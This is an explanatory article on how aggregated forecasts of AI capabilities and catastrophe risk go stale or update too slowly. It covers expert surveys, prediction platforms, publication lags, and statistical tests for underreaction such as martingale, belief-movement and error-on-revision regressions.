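# Staleness and slow updating in aggregated AI risk estimates

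## What is an aggregated AI risk estimate, and how does it go stale?

An aggregated AI risk estimate is a single number or probability distribution that combines the judgements of many people or the outputs of several models. Some give the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe by a certain year. Others give the year in which AI will reach some level of ability, and estimates of harm depend on these forecasts. Governments, research funders, investors and AI companies use both kinds to plan. They often see the estimates second-hand, in a report or briefing, months or years after the forecasters answered the question, and AI has changed in the meantime.

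### Five kinds of estimate

Many of the best-known figures come from one-off expert surveys. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest round, from autumn 2023. Its 2,778 respondents together gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. HLMI means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

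A repeated panel surveys the same people several times. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are chosen for their excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), if it comes this century, would come in 2050. AGI here meant roughly a system that beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Panellists also forecast the "time horizon", a benchmark score published by the evaluation group METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. At 80% success, the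 best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026.

On an open forecasting platform such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast and change it at any time, and the site combines the forecasts into a "community prediction". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that the Metaculus median for AGI was about 2033 in early 2026. This does not contradict the survey's estimate of 2047, because a platform has to define AGI by criteria that somebody can check, and AGI defined that way is usually easier to achieve than what survey respondents have in mind.

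Prediction markets such as Manifold turn the question into a bet. If a contract pays one dollar when an event happens and trades at 30 cents, the market's estimate is about 30%. Traders who disagree have a reason to move the price, but it is a weak one when the event is far off. If the contract settles in fourteen years, a trader who thinks the true chance is 40% can buy at 30 cents for an expected gain of a third. That is only about 2% a year, and the trader's money is tied up until the contract settles. A wrong price on a distant question can therefore last a long time.

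The last kind is the quantitative model. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, simulates how AI progress speeds up as AI systems take over AI research. Each run uses different assumptions and yields a date, and many runs yield a distribution of dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues presented this model's output alongside several simpler extrapolations. They forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term roughly means AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

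### The capability forecast inside a risk estimate

Forecasters may be giving a date, a benchmark score or a probability of harm, and even two dates can refer to very different events. In the 2023 survey, the median date for HLMI was 2047, and the median for "full automation of labor" was 69 years later, in 2116. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters tend to treat as one: a capability exists somewhere, people deploy it widely, and its effects on society become measurable. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

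A probability of harm usually has one of these dates inside it. Suppose that some catastrophe can happen only if AI first reaches a certain capability. Then

P(catastrophe by 2040) = P(capability by 2040) × P(catastrophe by 2040, given the capability by then).

Someone who puts the first factor at 40% and the second at 10% should report a risk of 4%. If new results lead them to raise the first factor to 70% and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 7%. If they still report 4%, they have in effect cut the second factor from 10% to a little under 6%, probably without meaning to. They might have a good reason, such as new models being easier to control than expected. But earlier arrival also leaves less time to prepare, which would push the second factor up. An unchanged risk figure after a large change in timelines therefore needs an explanation, though it may not be a mistake.

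Forecasters can show how an estimate depends on a particular event by giving a conditional forecast, which is a probability or quantity that assumes the event has occurred. Tetlock and colleagues (2026) did this for the United States economy in a working paper with the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. They collected overall forecasts, in which the median respondent in each group expected growth of 2.5% a year, and forecasts that assumed "rapid" AI progress. A reader who later comes to think rapid progress is more likely can reweight these forecasts without waiting for a new survey, which isn't possible with a single figure such as 4%.

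### Old information and underused information

A capability jump is a new AI result or release well above what most forecasters expected at that date. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is a good candidate. In its *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, Anthropic called the model a larger jump than most previous releases. On 8 May METR estimated the model's 80% time horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The increase to that level was about five sixths of the rise that LEAP's median expert had forecast for the whole period to the end of December. The system card was two weeks old when LEAP's survey opened, so either many panellists had not taken it in, or they doubted that the jump would show up in METR's figures, or they expected very little further progress in 2026.

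After a jump, an estimate can have two problems that are easy to confuse, staleness and slow updating. An estimate is stale when it rests on information older than what is available when somebody reads it. Slow updating, or underreaction, occurs when forecasters revise by less than the new evidence warrants, so that later revisions tend to go the same way. (A revision is the change in a forecast of the same event between two dates.) The 2047 figure would be stale today even if every respondent in 2023 had weighed the evidence perfectly. A community prediction that forecasters refreshed this morning can still suffer from slow updating if they moved it by two years when the evidence called for five. Asking again fixes staleness but not slow updating, because the same people may underreact again.

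The opposite of slow updating is overreaction, which means revising a forecast by more than the evidence warrants, so that later revisions tend to reverse earlier ones. AI news gives forecasters many chances to overreact. In January 2026, for example, Moltbook, a social network with more than a million AI agents, caught the public's attention, and then security researchers found that people were directing much of the activity. Anyone who had moved their forecast dates earlier because of Moltbook would have had to move them later again. A single revision in either direction shows little, since the evidence may really have changed. Distinguishing slow updating from overreaction requires a series of revisions and a formal test.

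### From the laboratory to the footnote

News of a new capability passes through eight stages. A laboratory has a working model, then releases it or at least describes it. Somebody measures the capability, forecasters notice, and they change their forecasts. The aggregate then changes, the organisers publish it, and other people cite it.

The first stage can be long. According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1, an early reasoning model, secret for ten months. The post argues that the gap has since shrunk because competition pushes companies to deploy models soon after testing them. Mythos Preview only partly fits this pattern. Anthropic described it to the public six weeks after staff began using it on 24 February 2026, but without a general release. Even when a company's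 information reaches the public, outsiders may get a conclusion without the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Lacking such evidence does not make an outside forecast stale by the definition above, since the evidence was never available, but the forecast still lags behind what insiders know.

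Measuring Mythos Preview took another month. A few people who follow AI closely then update very quickly. Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts five days after METR's report on Anthropic, and within two weeks *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) surveyed a round of reconsidered timelines. A survey respondent, however, may take weeks to hear of a result, and may then hold a changed opinion for months before anyone asks for it.

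The aggregate can also lag behind its members. A median moves only when forecasters cross it, so if the first people to notice a jump already expected early dates, they can all move their forecasts earlier without changing the median.

In some cases, publication and citation add the most delay. The 2023 survey came out as a preprint in January 2024 and in a journal in October 2025. Its successor, fielded in 2024, was still listed as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of 31 October 2025; the results are now available in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. So when Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that the most recent large expert survey put HLMI at 2047, they were reporting answers more than two years old. They correctly cited the journal version, so the reference is dated 2025, and a reader who goes by that date will mistake opinions from 2023 for opinions from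 2025.

Modest delays add up. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model that can carry out week-long software projects, a research group surveys experts every June, and a government department later quotes the survey result.

| Stage | Date | Days since previous stage | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff start using the model | 10 January 2027 | – | 0 |
| The company releases it | 1 March 2027 | 50 | 50 |
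| An evaluator posts a measurement | 5 April 2027 | 35 | 85 |
| The typical expert hears of it | 20 April 2027 | 15 | 100 |
| Experts enter new forecasts as the survey opens | 1 June 2027 | 42 | 142 |
| Organisers compute the new median | 15 July 2027 | 44 | 186 |
| They publish it | 1 October 2027 | 78 | 264 |
| The department quotes it in a strategy paper | 15 February 2028 | 137 | 401 |

The department's figure reflects the state of the art thirteen months earlier, even though nobody was especially slow and no single step took five months. From 2019 to 2025, METR's time horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months. At that pace, the tasks AI can handle would have become about 3.7 times as long over those 401 days. If the evaluator had posted its measurement in July, just after the survey closed, the experts would have had to wait until the following June to reflect it in their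 answers, and the total delay would have been about two years.

Slow updating adds to this problem. Suppose the experts' median was 2040 before the release, the evidence warranted 2034, and they moved to 2037. The department then has an estimate that is thirteen months old and was already three years off when the experts gave it. Faster publication could shorten the delay but would not correct the three-year error.

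A survey's schedule also determines how old its figures are when people use them. If organisers run it once a year and publish the results four months later, the newest available figure is between four and sixteen months old, with an average age of ten months. Running it monthly with the same lag would reduce the average to four and a half months.

### When lateness costs more than noise

An estimate can also be wrong because it is noisy, varying randomly from one reading to the next. For some purposes noise is a smaller problem than staleness, because averaging reduces independent errors but not shared ones. If four independent estimates each have a root-mean-square error of three years, in random directions, their mean will have a root-mean-square error of one and a half years. But if all four are three years too late because they rely on last year's models, their mean will also be three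 years too late.

How much harm a stale estimate does depends on the decision it informs. Sarma and colleagues argue that security measures should respond to what models can demonstrably do, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it. If the estimate is late in such a case, safeguards could come after the danger. They also warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. The annual cycle of the *International AI Safety Report* has already proved too slow, and the January 2025 edition needed two updates before the end of the year.

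For research funding and computing infrastructure, by contrast, a steady forecast that is a year old may do less damage than a current one that swings, because programmes take years to mature and stopping and restarting them each time a forecast jumps wastes money. Acting too early also does harm, for example by imposing rules that burden small firms more than large ones or by diverting money from present problems. In labour policy, the harm from a late forecast depends on the measure. A government can wait for actual job losses before it pays out support, so a late forecast does little harm there. But retraining schemes and benefit systems take years of legislation to build, and a government that relied on a late forecast to decide when to start would not have them ready.

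## How can slow updating be told apart from ordinary error?

Showing that experts moved their forecast to 2037 when the evidence supported 2034 requires knowing which date the evidence supported, and usually nobody does. Economists had the same problem with forecasts of inflation and growth. They got around it by studying how forecasts change over time, because the revisions of a forecaster who uses all the available information should follow a certain pattern, whatever the right answer turns out to be.

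### Why a wrong forecast proves little

Suppose a panel puts a 10% chance on an AI system winning some contest by the end of the year, and a system wins it in October. The panel may have been slow to take in the latest results, but 10% may also have been the right estimate, since events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

A run of misses is better evidence that something went wrong, but it still doesn't show that the panel was slow. If the panel gave 10% to each of twenty unrelated events and eight of them happened, bad luck is a poor explanation, since the chance of eight or more would be about 1 in 2,400 if those forecasts were right. But the panellists may have started with a poor idea of how hard the tasks were and then responded fully to every new result, so evidence of slow updating has to come from their revisions. A reader can correct for slow updating by extending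 each revision further in the same direction, but if the panel responded fully from a wrong starting point, extending its revisions may only make them overshoot.

### The martingale property

Write p(today) for the probability a forecaster gives now and p(next month) for the one they will give in a month. If they use everything they know, then

E[p(next month)] = p(today),

where E is the average over all the news that might arrive in between, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks it is. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The reasoning behind it is simple. Someone who expects, on average, to be at 30% next month already has grounds for saying 30% now.

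Joe Carlsmith's essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) discusses people who grow more worried about AI each time they try a new model. Their reaction makes sense if the improvement surprised them, but if they expected it, they should have been just as worried beforehand.

Carlsmith also explains that, contrary to a common misreading, people can reasonably predict the direction of their next revision, provided the possible rises and falls balance once weighted by probability. Somebody who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to read the result in the newspaper, should expect to become surer. They have a 99% chance of rising by one point and a 1% chance of falling by 99, so the expected change is zero. In his AI example, someone thinks it 80% likely that GPT-6, then a future model, will be "scary smart", and would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and at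 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. It will probably rise by 8 points later, but may fall by 32. Carlsmith worries that people will instead say 18% today, because a frighteningly capable model still seems abstract, and then jump to 50% when they encounter it.

The property also limits the chance a forecaster can give to a large rise in their own estimate. Someone at 5% cannot consistently think it more than 50% likely that they will ever reach 10%, because a chance above one half of being at 10% would justify more than 5% now. In general, the chance that an estimate ever rises x-fold is at most 1 in x. Carlsmith put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% in 2021 and more than doubled the figure soon afterwards. The increase alone doesn't show slow updating, since he could consistently have given a doubling almost a 50% chance. The components of his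 estimate are better evidence. He had given a 65% chance that advanced, agentic AI systems would exist by 2070, so his 5% implied a risk of only about 8% once they did, and on reflection he expected to be far more worried than that when he saw them.

Some estimates of risk should nevertheless rise most of the time. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the example of a passenger on a riverboat who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall there would be big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. If the river has no waterfall, there will be a sign saying so a mile downstream. Four times out of five the passenger will find no sign, and the risk will rise to 10%; otherwise it will drop to zero. Similarly, a person who thinks AGI is likely this century, and that it would carry a small risk, should expect to grow somewhat more worried as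 AGI approaches. But a passenger who finds no sign and raises the estimate to 50% has either learned something unexpected about the size of the waterfall or started with the wrong estimate.

Slow updating shows up as a predictable average change in estimates across many questions. If an outsider using only information that was public at the time can forecast which way and how far the estimates will move on average, the forecasters left information unused. A risk estimate that rises after several AI releases in a row does not by itself show slow updating.

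### Comparing movement with certainty gained

One formal test compares how much a forecaster's probabilities move with how much certainty the forecaster gains. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p(1−p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If a forecaster's expected revision is always zero (the martingale property), expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty over any period. For a single revision from p to q, movement minus uncertainty reduction equals (2p−1)(p−q). The forecaster knows 2p−1 before the revision, and p−q is zero on average, so the expected difference is zero.

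Take a 10% forecast that resolves in one step:

| Outcome | Chance | Squared movement | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens (10% → 100%) | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| It doesn't happen (10% → 0%) | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Weighted average | | 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09 | 0.09 |

Average movement equals the average uncertainty removed, but the two differ in each individual outcome. The forecaster moved nine times as much as the uncertainty removed in one case and a ninth as much in the other, although the forecast was the same good 10% in both.

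Longer paths are more informative about overreaction than about slow updating. If a forecast starts at 50% and eventually resolves, a rational forecaster has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69, so a single path with more movement than that can count as evidence of overreaction. However little a single path moves, that alone isn't evidence of slow updating. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win if he gets through the campaign without a gaffe. Suppose the campaign lasts a hundred days and his chance of avoiding a gaffe starts at 50%. If he makes none, his chance rises to 100% in tiny steps, and total movement comes to less than 0.003, although uncertainty has fallen by 0.25. The forecast would look too slow to an observer even though it was exactly right. Many questions about AI catastrophe have the same form, because each uneventful month is a small piece of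 good news.

The remedy is to pool many forecasts, and Augenblick and Rabin suggest as a rule of thumb that the pooled data should contain total movement of at least 3. A question that starts at 10% and resolves adds 0.09 on average, so about 33 of them would be enough. A long-range forecast revised from 10% to 12% adds only 0.0004, so reaching the threshold would take 7,500 such revisions. The test is therefore practical for a platform with hundreds of short-term questions about benchmark scores and product launches, but close to useless for a handful of annual estimates of extinction risk.

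The test can also mislead about the kind of error. Because of the factor (2p−1), it measures a tendency to drift towards or away from 50%. Over many balanced questions, slow updating correctly shows up as too little movement. But suppose forecasters should have gone straight from 10% to 50% and instead rose in four steps of ten points. Movement is 0.04, uncertainty has risen by 0.16, and the test registers too much movement. If most of the questions in a sample are about AI capabilities, and their forecasts start low and rise in response to the same good results, slow updating could look like overreaction.

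Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified, which is a reason not to assume that forecasters are slow. Random noise in the reported numbers also raises the measure, but Augenblick and Rabin suggest that very large random errors may be better treated as irrationality than as a nuisance to remove.

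The test does not work on forecast dates. A swing in a probability can be called large or small because probabilities have a fixed scale from 0 to 1. Dates have no such scale, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values could be the likely result of rational updating under some process. An analyst who has only the headline date for AGI therefore cannot use the test, but one who has the full distribution can use it to track a probability, such as that of AGI by the end of 2035.

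### Regressing errors on revisions

Economists have a more direct test of slow updating. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) pointed out that if a forecast contains all the information available at the time, neither later revisions nor the eventual error should be correlated with earlier revisions. Forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices failed this test. In 50 of his 51 tests, revisions tended to be followed by revisions in the same direction.

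Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, turned this idea into a measure of how slow forecasters are. They regress the forecast error on the latest revision:

outcome − current forecast = a + b × (current forecast − previous forecast) + noise.

If forecasters use all available information, b is zero. A positive b means outcomes tend to lie further in the direction of the revision, so forecasters revised too little. A negative b means they revised too much.

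An example shows what the size of b means. Suppose new results raise the right answer to a question from 20% to 30%. Each month, a random 40% of the forecasters revisit the question and move to 30%, while the rest leave their forecasts unchanged.

| Month | Average forecast | Revision (points) | Remaining error (points) | Error ÷ revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 26.4% | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
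| 3 | 27.84% | 1.44 | 2.16 | 1.5 |

The remaining error is always 1.5 times the last revision, so b is 1.5. In general, if a share s of forecasters do not revise in each period, b = s/(1−s), so an estimate of b gives the share as s = b/(1+b). Here that is 1.5/2.5, or the 60% who did not revise. b measures how slowly the average moves but does not identify the cause, since forecasters who review their estimates every month but adjust them only part of the way can produce the same numbers.

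In practice, analysts observe only whether the event happened, so they have an outcome of 0% or 100% instead of the right answer of 30%. Outcomes average out to the right answers over many questions, but a single outcome is very noisy. Its standard deviation is about 46 points, while the error to be found in the first month is 6 points. The regression also can't be run until outcomes are known, which rules it out for AGI in the 2040s. Nordhaus's test compares revisions with earlier revisions, so it can be run before the outcome is known. In the worked case each revision is 0.6 times the one before, which again gives the share of forecasters who didn't update, and the analyst needs only three successive forecasts of the same event. This is probably the most useful of the formal tests for long-range AI questions.

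An average forecast can be slow to update even if no individual forecaster is. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the regression on 22 series of economic forecasts, first for the average forecaster and then for individuals. The averages mostly underreacted, as Coibion and Gorodnichenko had found, but individuals typically overreacted. This is possible because people respond to different pieces of news. If four forecasters in ten hear of a result that warrants a move of 10 points, and each of them moves 15, the average moves by only 6. Telling these forecasters to react more strongly would improve the average this month but make every informed forecaster less accurate. Fuhrer, in a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, instead finds significant underreaction among individual professional forecasters and consumers. This disagreement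 is a good reason to run the test at both levels whenever a panel such as LEAP releases individual forecasts, and not to use a slow median as evidence of how individuals update.

### Event studies around a release

An event study measures how a forecast or price changes around particular dates. Researchers set the date of each AI release as day 0 and average the changes across many releases, from some weeks before to some weeks after. If forecasters take in the news at once, the average jumps up or down on day 0 and then shows no further trend. If they update slowly, it keeps moving in the same direction, and if they overreact, it partly reverses.

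*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) applies the method to US government bond yields, which should respond if investors change their minds about long-run growth or catastrophe. It examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Outsiders sometimes have a model before the public does (METR had GPT-4.5 a week early), so the main analysis uses a window from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after.

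Yields move for many reasons, so the economists estimated how large a movement chance alone would produce. They drew 5,000 random sets of placebo dates, matching the number of real releases in each year, and repeated the whole calculation on each set. This assumes that release dates within a year are as good as random, which fails if one laboratory rushes out a model in response to another's. So they also kept the real dates and shifted the yield series forwards and backwards by up to 199 trading days. Yields fell around the releases. For windows of 15 trading days on either side, the p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect) was 0.04 with placebo dates and 0.08 with shifted series, after correcting for testing many bonds at once. With 30 days on either side, the p-values were 0.13 and 0.15.

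That loss of precision is a serious problem for detecting slow updating, because slow responses take long windows to measure. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2008), in *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?*, tracked average forecast errors after identifiable shocks to the economy and found that the errors took between six months and a year to halve. If AI forecasters were equally slow and adjusted at a steady rate, the six weeks after a release would contain only 8% to 15% of their response. But a window of a year would contain dozens of other releases. The sample has sixteen release dates in 2025 alone, so even with the six-week windows, an average trading day that year fell within nearly four of them. Andrews and Farboodi handle the overlap with a regression that treats each day's change as the sum of contributions from all nearby releases, but this separates the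 contributions correctly only if every release has the same effect.

Releases do not all have the same effect, since some disappoint. Andrews and Farboodi sorted 30 releases by whether the Metaculus median for AGI moved earlier or later in the 15 days on either side. The median moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13, and the fall in bond yields was concentrated around the first group. Averaging the forecast's movement across all 30 could show almost no change, even if forecasters had responded strongly every time. However, this sorting cannot be used to test whether Metaculus moved enough, because it uses the forecast's own movement to classify the news as good or bad. That test needs a separate measure of surprise, such as a model's benchmark score minus the score that forecasters had predicted for that date.

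The result can also depend on which events a study pools. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, separated open models, which anyone can download, from closed models, which the developer keeps on its own servers. Yields fell around releases of closed models, as in the original study, but rose around releases of open ones. Pooling can also hide differences in how people respond to weak and strong evidence. In the experiments and market data of Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. Averaging one real capability jump with ten minor releases might therefore make forecasters' responses look about right.

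### What can pass for slow updating

All these tests need many independent surprises so that good and bad luck average out, and the short history of modern AI contains few. Suppose a forecaster thinks the world is either fast, with an 80% chance of a big AI advance in any given year, or slow, with a 30% chance. The forecaster starts with a 30% probability that the world is fast. After three years of big advances, a perfectly rational forecaster will have moved from 30% to 53%, 75% and then 89%. Because every revision goes the same way, someone reviewing the record would probably diagnose slow updating. Yet the forecaster initially had to expect three straight advances with 17% probability, and in every other case at least one revision would have been downward.

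Longer records don't necessarily remove the problem. In *Learning About the Long Run*, Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) simulated forecasters who update rationally but don't know how persistent changes in interest rates are. Over a sample of about forty years, these forecasters fail the standard tests much as real professionals do. Quarterly changes reveal little about the long run, so a starting belief that was reasonable in 1951, after generations of stable rates, takes decades to correct. In simulations where the true process was known, forecasters who began by expecting too little persistence seemed to underreact, and those who began by expecting too much seemed to overreact. I'm inclined to read most evidence on AGI dates with this possibility in mind.

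**Overlapping questions.** A platform may have twenty questions that all depend on how fast AI improves, so the release of one impressive model shifts the forecasts on all of them. If the revisions have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the average of the twenty is about as informative as the average of 1.2 independent questions. An analyst who treats them as twenty independent observations will find a statistically significant drift even though the forecasts all responded to the same piece of news. Grouping the revisions by the event that caused them gives a more accurate sample size, which is usually small.

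"AGI" often means different things across sources and years, so a changed date may not be a revision. The Metaculus question that Andrews and Farboodi used requires a single system to pass an adversarial Turing test, show general robotic ability and do well on several knowledge benchmarks. Judged by that question, 13 of the releases were bad news. On other questions they examined, such as whether an AI with human-level intelligence would exist before 2040, those 13 releases seemed to be good news on average. A forecaster might reasonably conclude from a single model that language abilities were ahead of schedule and robotics was behind.

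**Changing respondents.** Suppose half the people in a survey expect AGI in 2035 and half in 2055, for an average of 2045. Next year the organisers invite more people from AI companies, and 70% of the new sample expects AGI in 2035. The average is now 2041, although nobody has changed their mind. A change in the sample in the other direction could hide a real revision. The economists' surveys have this problem too, because their panellists come and go. Bordalo and colleagues therefore checked that their results held for the people who had answered in both of the quarters they compared. Researchers cannot make that check with an AI survey that draws a fresh sample each time.

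The median date in AGI forecasts should move later each year that AGI doesn't arrive, even without bad news about AI. Suppose AGI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year. At the start of 2027, the median date is thirteen and a half years away, in mid-2040. If AGI has not arrived a year later and nothing else has changed, the median is still thirteen and a half years away, in mid-2041. Similarly, if a panel gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving within the year and it didn't, the new median should be the date by which the panel had previously given a 55% chance. This drift doesn't violate the martingale property, which also averages in the cases where AGI did arrive, 5% in the first example. But anyone who studies a series of AGI forecasts is looking at a history in which AGI has not arrived.

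Probabilities with a fixed deadline drift for the same reason. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay imagined a 1% risk of AI catastrophe each year until 2050 and none after that. The total risk through 2050 would fall from 21% at the start of 2027 to 10% at the start of 2041, only because years had passed without a catastrophe.

Analysts therefore have to compare a forecast with where it would have moved without news. In the example with a constant 5% yearly chance, a forecaster who still says mid-2040 at the start of 2028 has in effect raised that chance to 5.4%. If the median moves two months earlier over the year, the real revision is fourteen months.

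## How much have surveys of AI researchers and experts moved?

AI researchers' combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then became thirteen years earlier over the next fourteen months. AI Impacts has asked about HLMI in almost the same words since 2016, so its surveys are a rare long record of what the field expects. They are much less useful for tracking how individual researchers change their minds, because different people answer each time.

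### The dates from 2016 to 2023

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be reached, meaning that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. Others forecast "full automation of labor", which applies the same standard to every *occupation*. Both questions are about what is feasible, whether or not companies adopt it. The forecast dates below for the 2022 and 2023 surveys are from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

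| Survey | Respondents | When they answered | First results | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | mid-2016 | May 2017 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | June–August 2022 | August 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | October 2023 | January 2024 | 2047 | 2116 |

From 2016 to 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier and the date for full automation moved 26 years later, even though OpenAI released its large language model GPT-3 in 2020. The one-year change understates how far opinion on HLMI shifted, because the date would have drifted to 2067 by 2022 if researchers had assumed a constant yearly chance and seen no news. On that assumption, they moved HLMI about seven years earlier, or a little over one year per calendar year. With the same adjustment, the next revision was about fourteen years in fourteen months,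 roughly ten times as fast.

AI Impacts called those fourteen months "eventful", and they included the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The forecast for full automation moved 48 years earlier over the same period, compared with thirteen years for HLMI, but the two waits shrank by similar proportions. The wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24 and the wait for full automation from 142 years to 93, both a little over a third. Both changes would follow if researchers had decided that AI was progressing about one and a half times as fast as they had thought.

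Whether researchers were slow to update before 2022 depends on how much of the 2023 revision they could have made earlier. GPT-3 had shown in 2020 that a larger language model could pick up tasks nobody had trained it for, and a researcher who extrapolated from it should have found GPT-4 less surprising. To the extent that respondents in 2023 were catching up with that evidence, they had been updating slowly. But nobody in 2020 could be sure that the trend would continue, so its continuation was new evidence. Two revisions, made by different groups of people, aren't enough to tell how much of the change was catching up.

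### What the question format does to the date

In 2023, AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and asked the other half for its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The median respondent asked for years put the 50% point 20 years away, in 2043. The median respondent asked for probabilities gave only 30% for that date, and reached 50% at 40 years, in 2063. AI Impacts assigned the two formats at random, so this 20-year gap comes from the format rather than from differences between the respondents. The gap is larger than the whole revision between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

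The choice between tasks and occupations matters even more. Among people asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50%, the median answer was 20 years away for HLMI (every task) and 70 years away for full automation (every occupation). A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, or come close, so at least one group's median must be far from what its members would say after considering both questions together.

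Grace and her colleagues then combined thousands of answers into one date. They fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three points and averaged the curves' probabilities for each year. That average reaches 50% in 2047. Each curve is a gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable parameters, so it often can't pass through all three points. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. The combined forecast barely changed when Adamczewski substituted curves that match every answer exactly. Taking the median of the curves instead of their mean makes the forecast more concentrated but has little effect on the 50% date.

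When Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight, the 50% date became 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Comparing this 2073 with the 2060 from 2022 would suggest that researchers had moved their forecast thirteen years later, when a like-for-like comparison shows they moved it thirteen years earlier. This mistake would be easy to make because AI Impacts planned to use Adamczewski's code for its later surveys. A newer headline date is comparable with 2047 only if both come from the same question and the same calculation.

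Averaging probabilities also hides some kinds of updating. In Adamczewski's example, one forecaster stays at 10% while a more sceptical one moves from 0.1% to 1%. The sceptic's estimate has risen tenfold, but the average rises only from 5.05% to 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds, another way of combining forecasts, would rise from 1.0% to 3.2%. But it fails on these surveys because many respondents answer 0% or 100%, and a single 0% can pull the result to zero however many other people disagree. So the published figure would barely change if a large number of researchers went from dismissing early HLMI to thinking it merely unlikely.

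Rounding probably hides more of the change in researchers' estimates. The median answers for HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years in one format and 10%, 30% and 50% in the other. A researcher whose real estimate falls from 20 years to 18 may well write 20 again. AI Impacts counts years from the date of the survey, so an answer of "20 years" refers to a date one year later in each annual survey.

Few people who quote the survey mention any of this. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found that six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither. He recommends quoting the dates for a 20% and an 80% chance instead of a single median, and showing how much respondents disagree. The middle half of respondents gave chances of automation by 2048 ranging from 1% to 60%.

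### Different respondents each time

If AI Impacts keeps the question and the calculation the same, most of these problems should affect each survey in a similar way and distort the change between surveys less than the forecast date itself. The change in respondents is a harder problem. In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added four more publication venues and wrote to around 20,000 people, 15% of whom took part. Nobody can compute an individual's revision from these data, so we can't tell whether a typical researcher's forecast moved by thirteen years, or whether some moved by thirty and the rest did not change.

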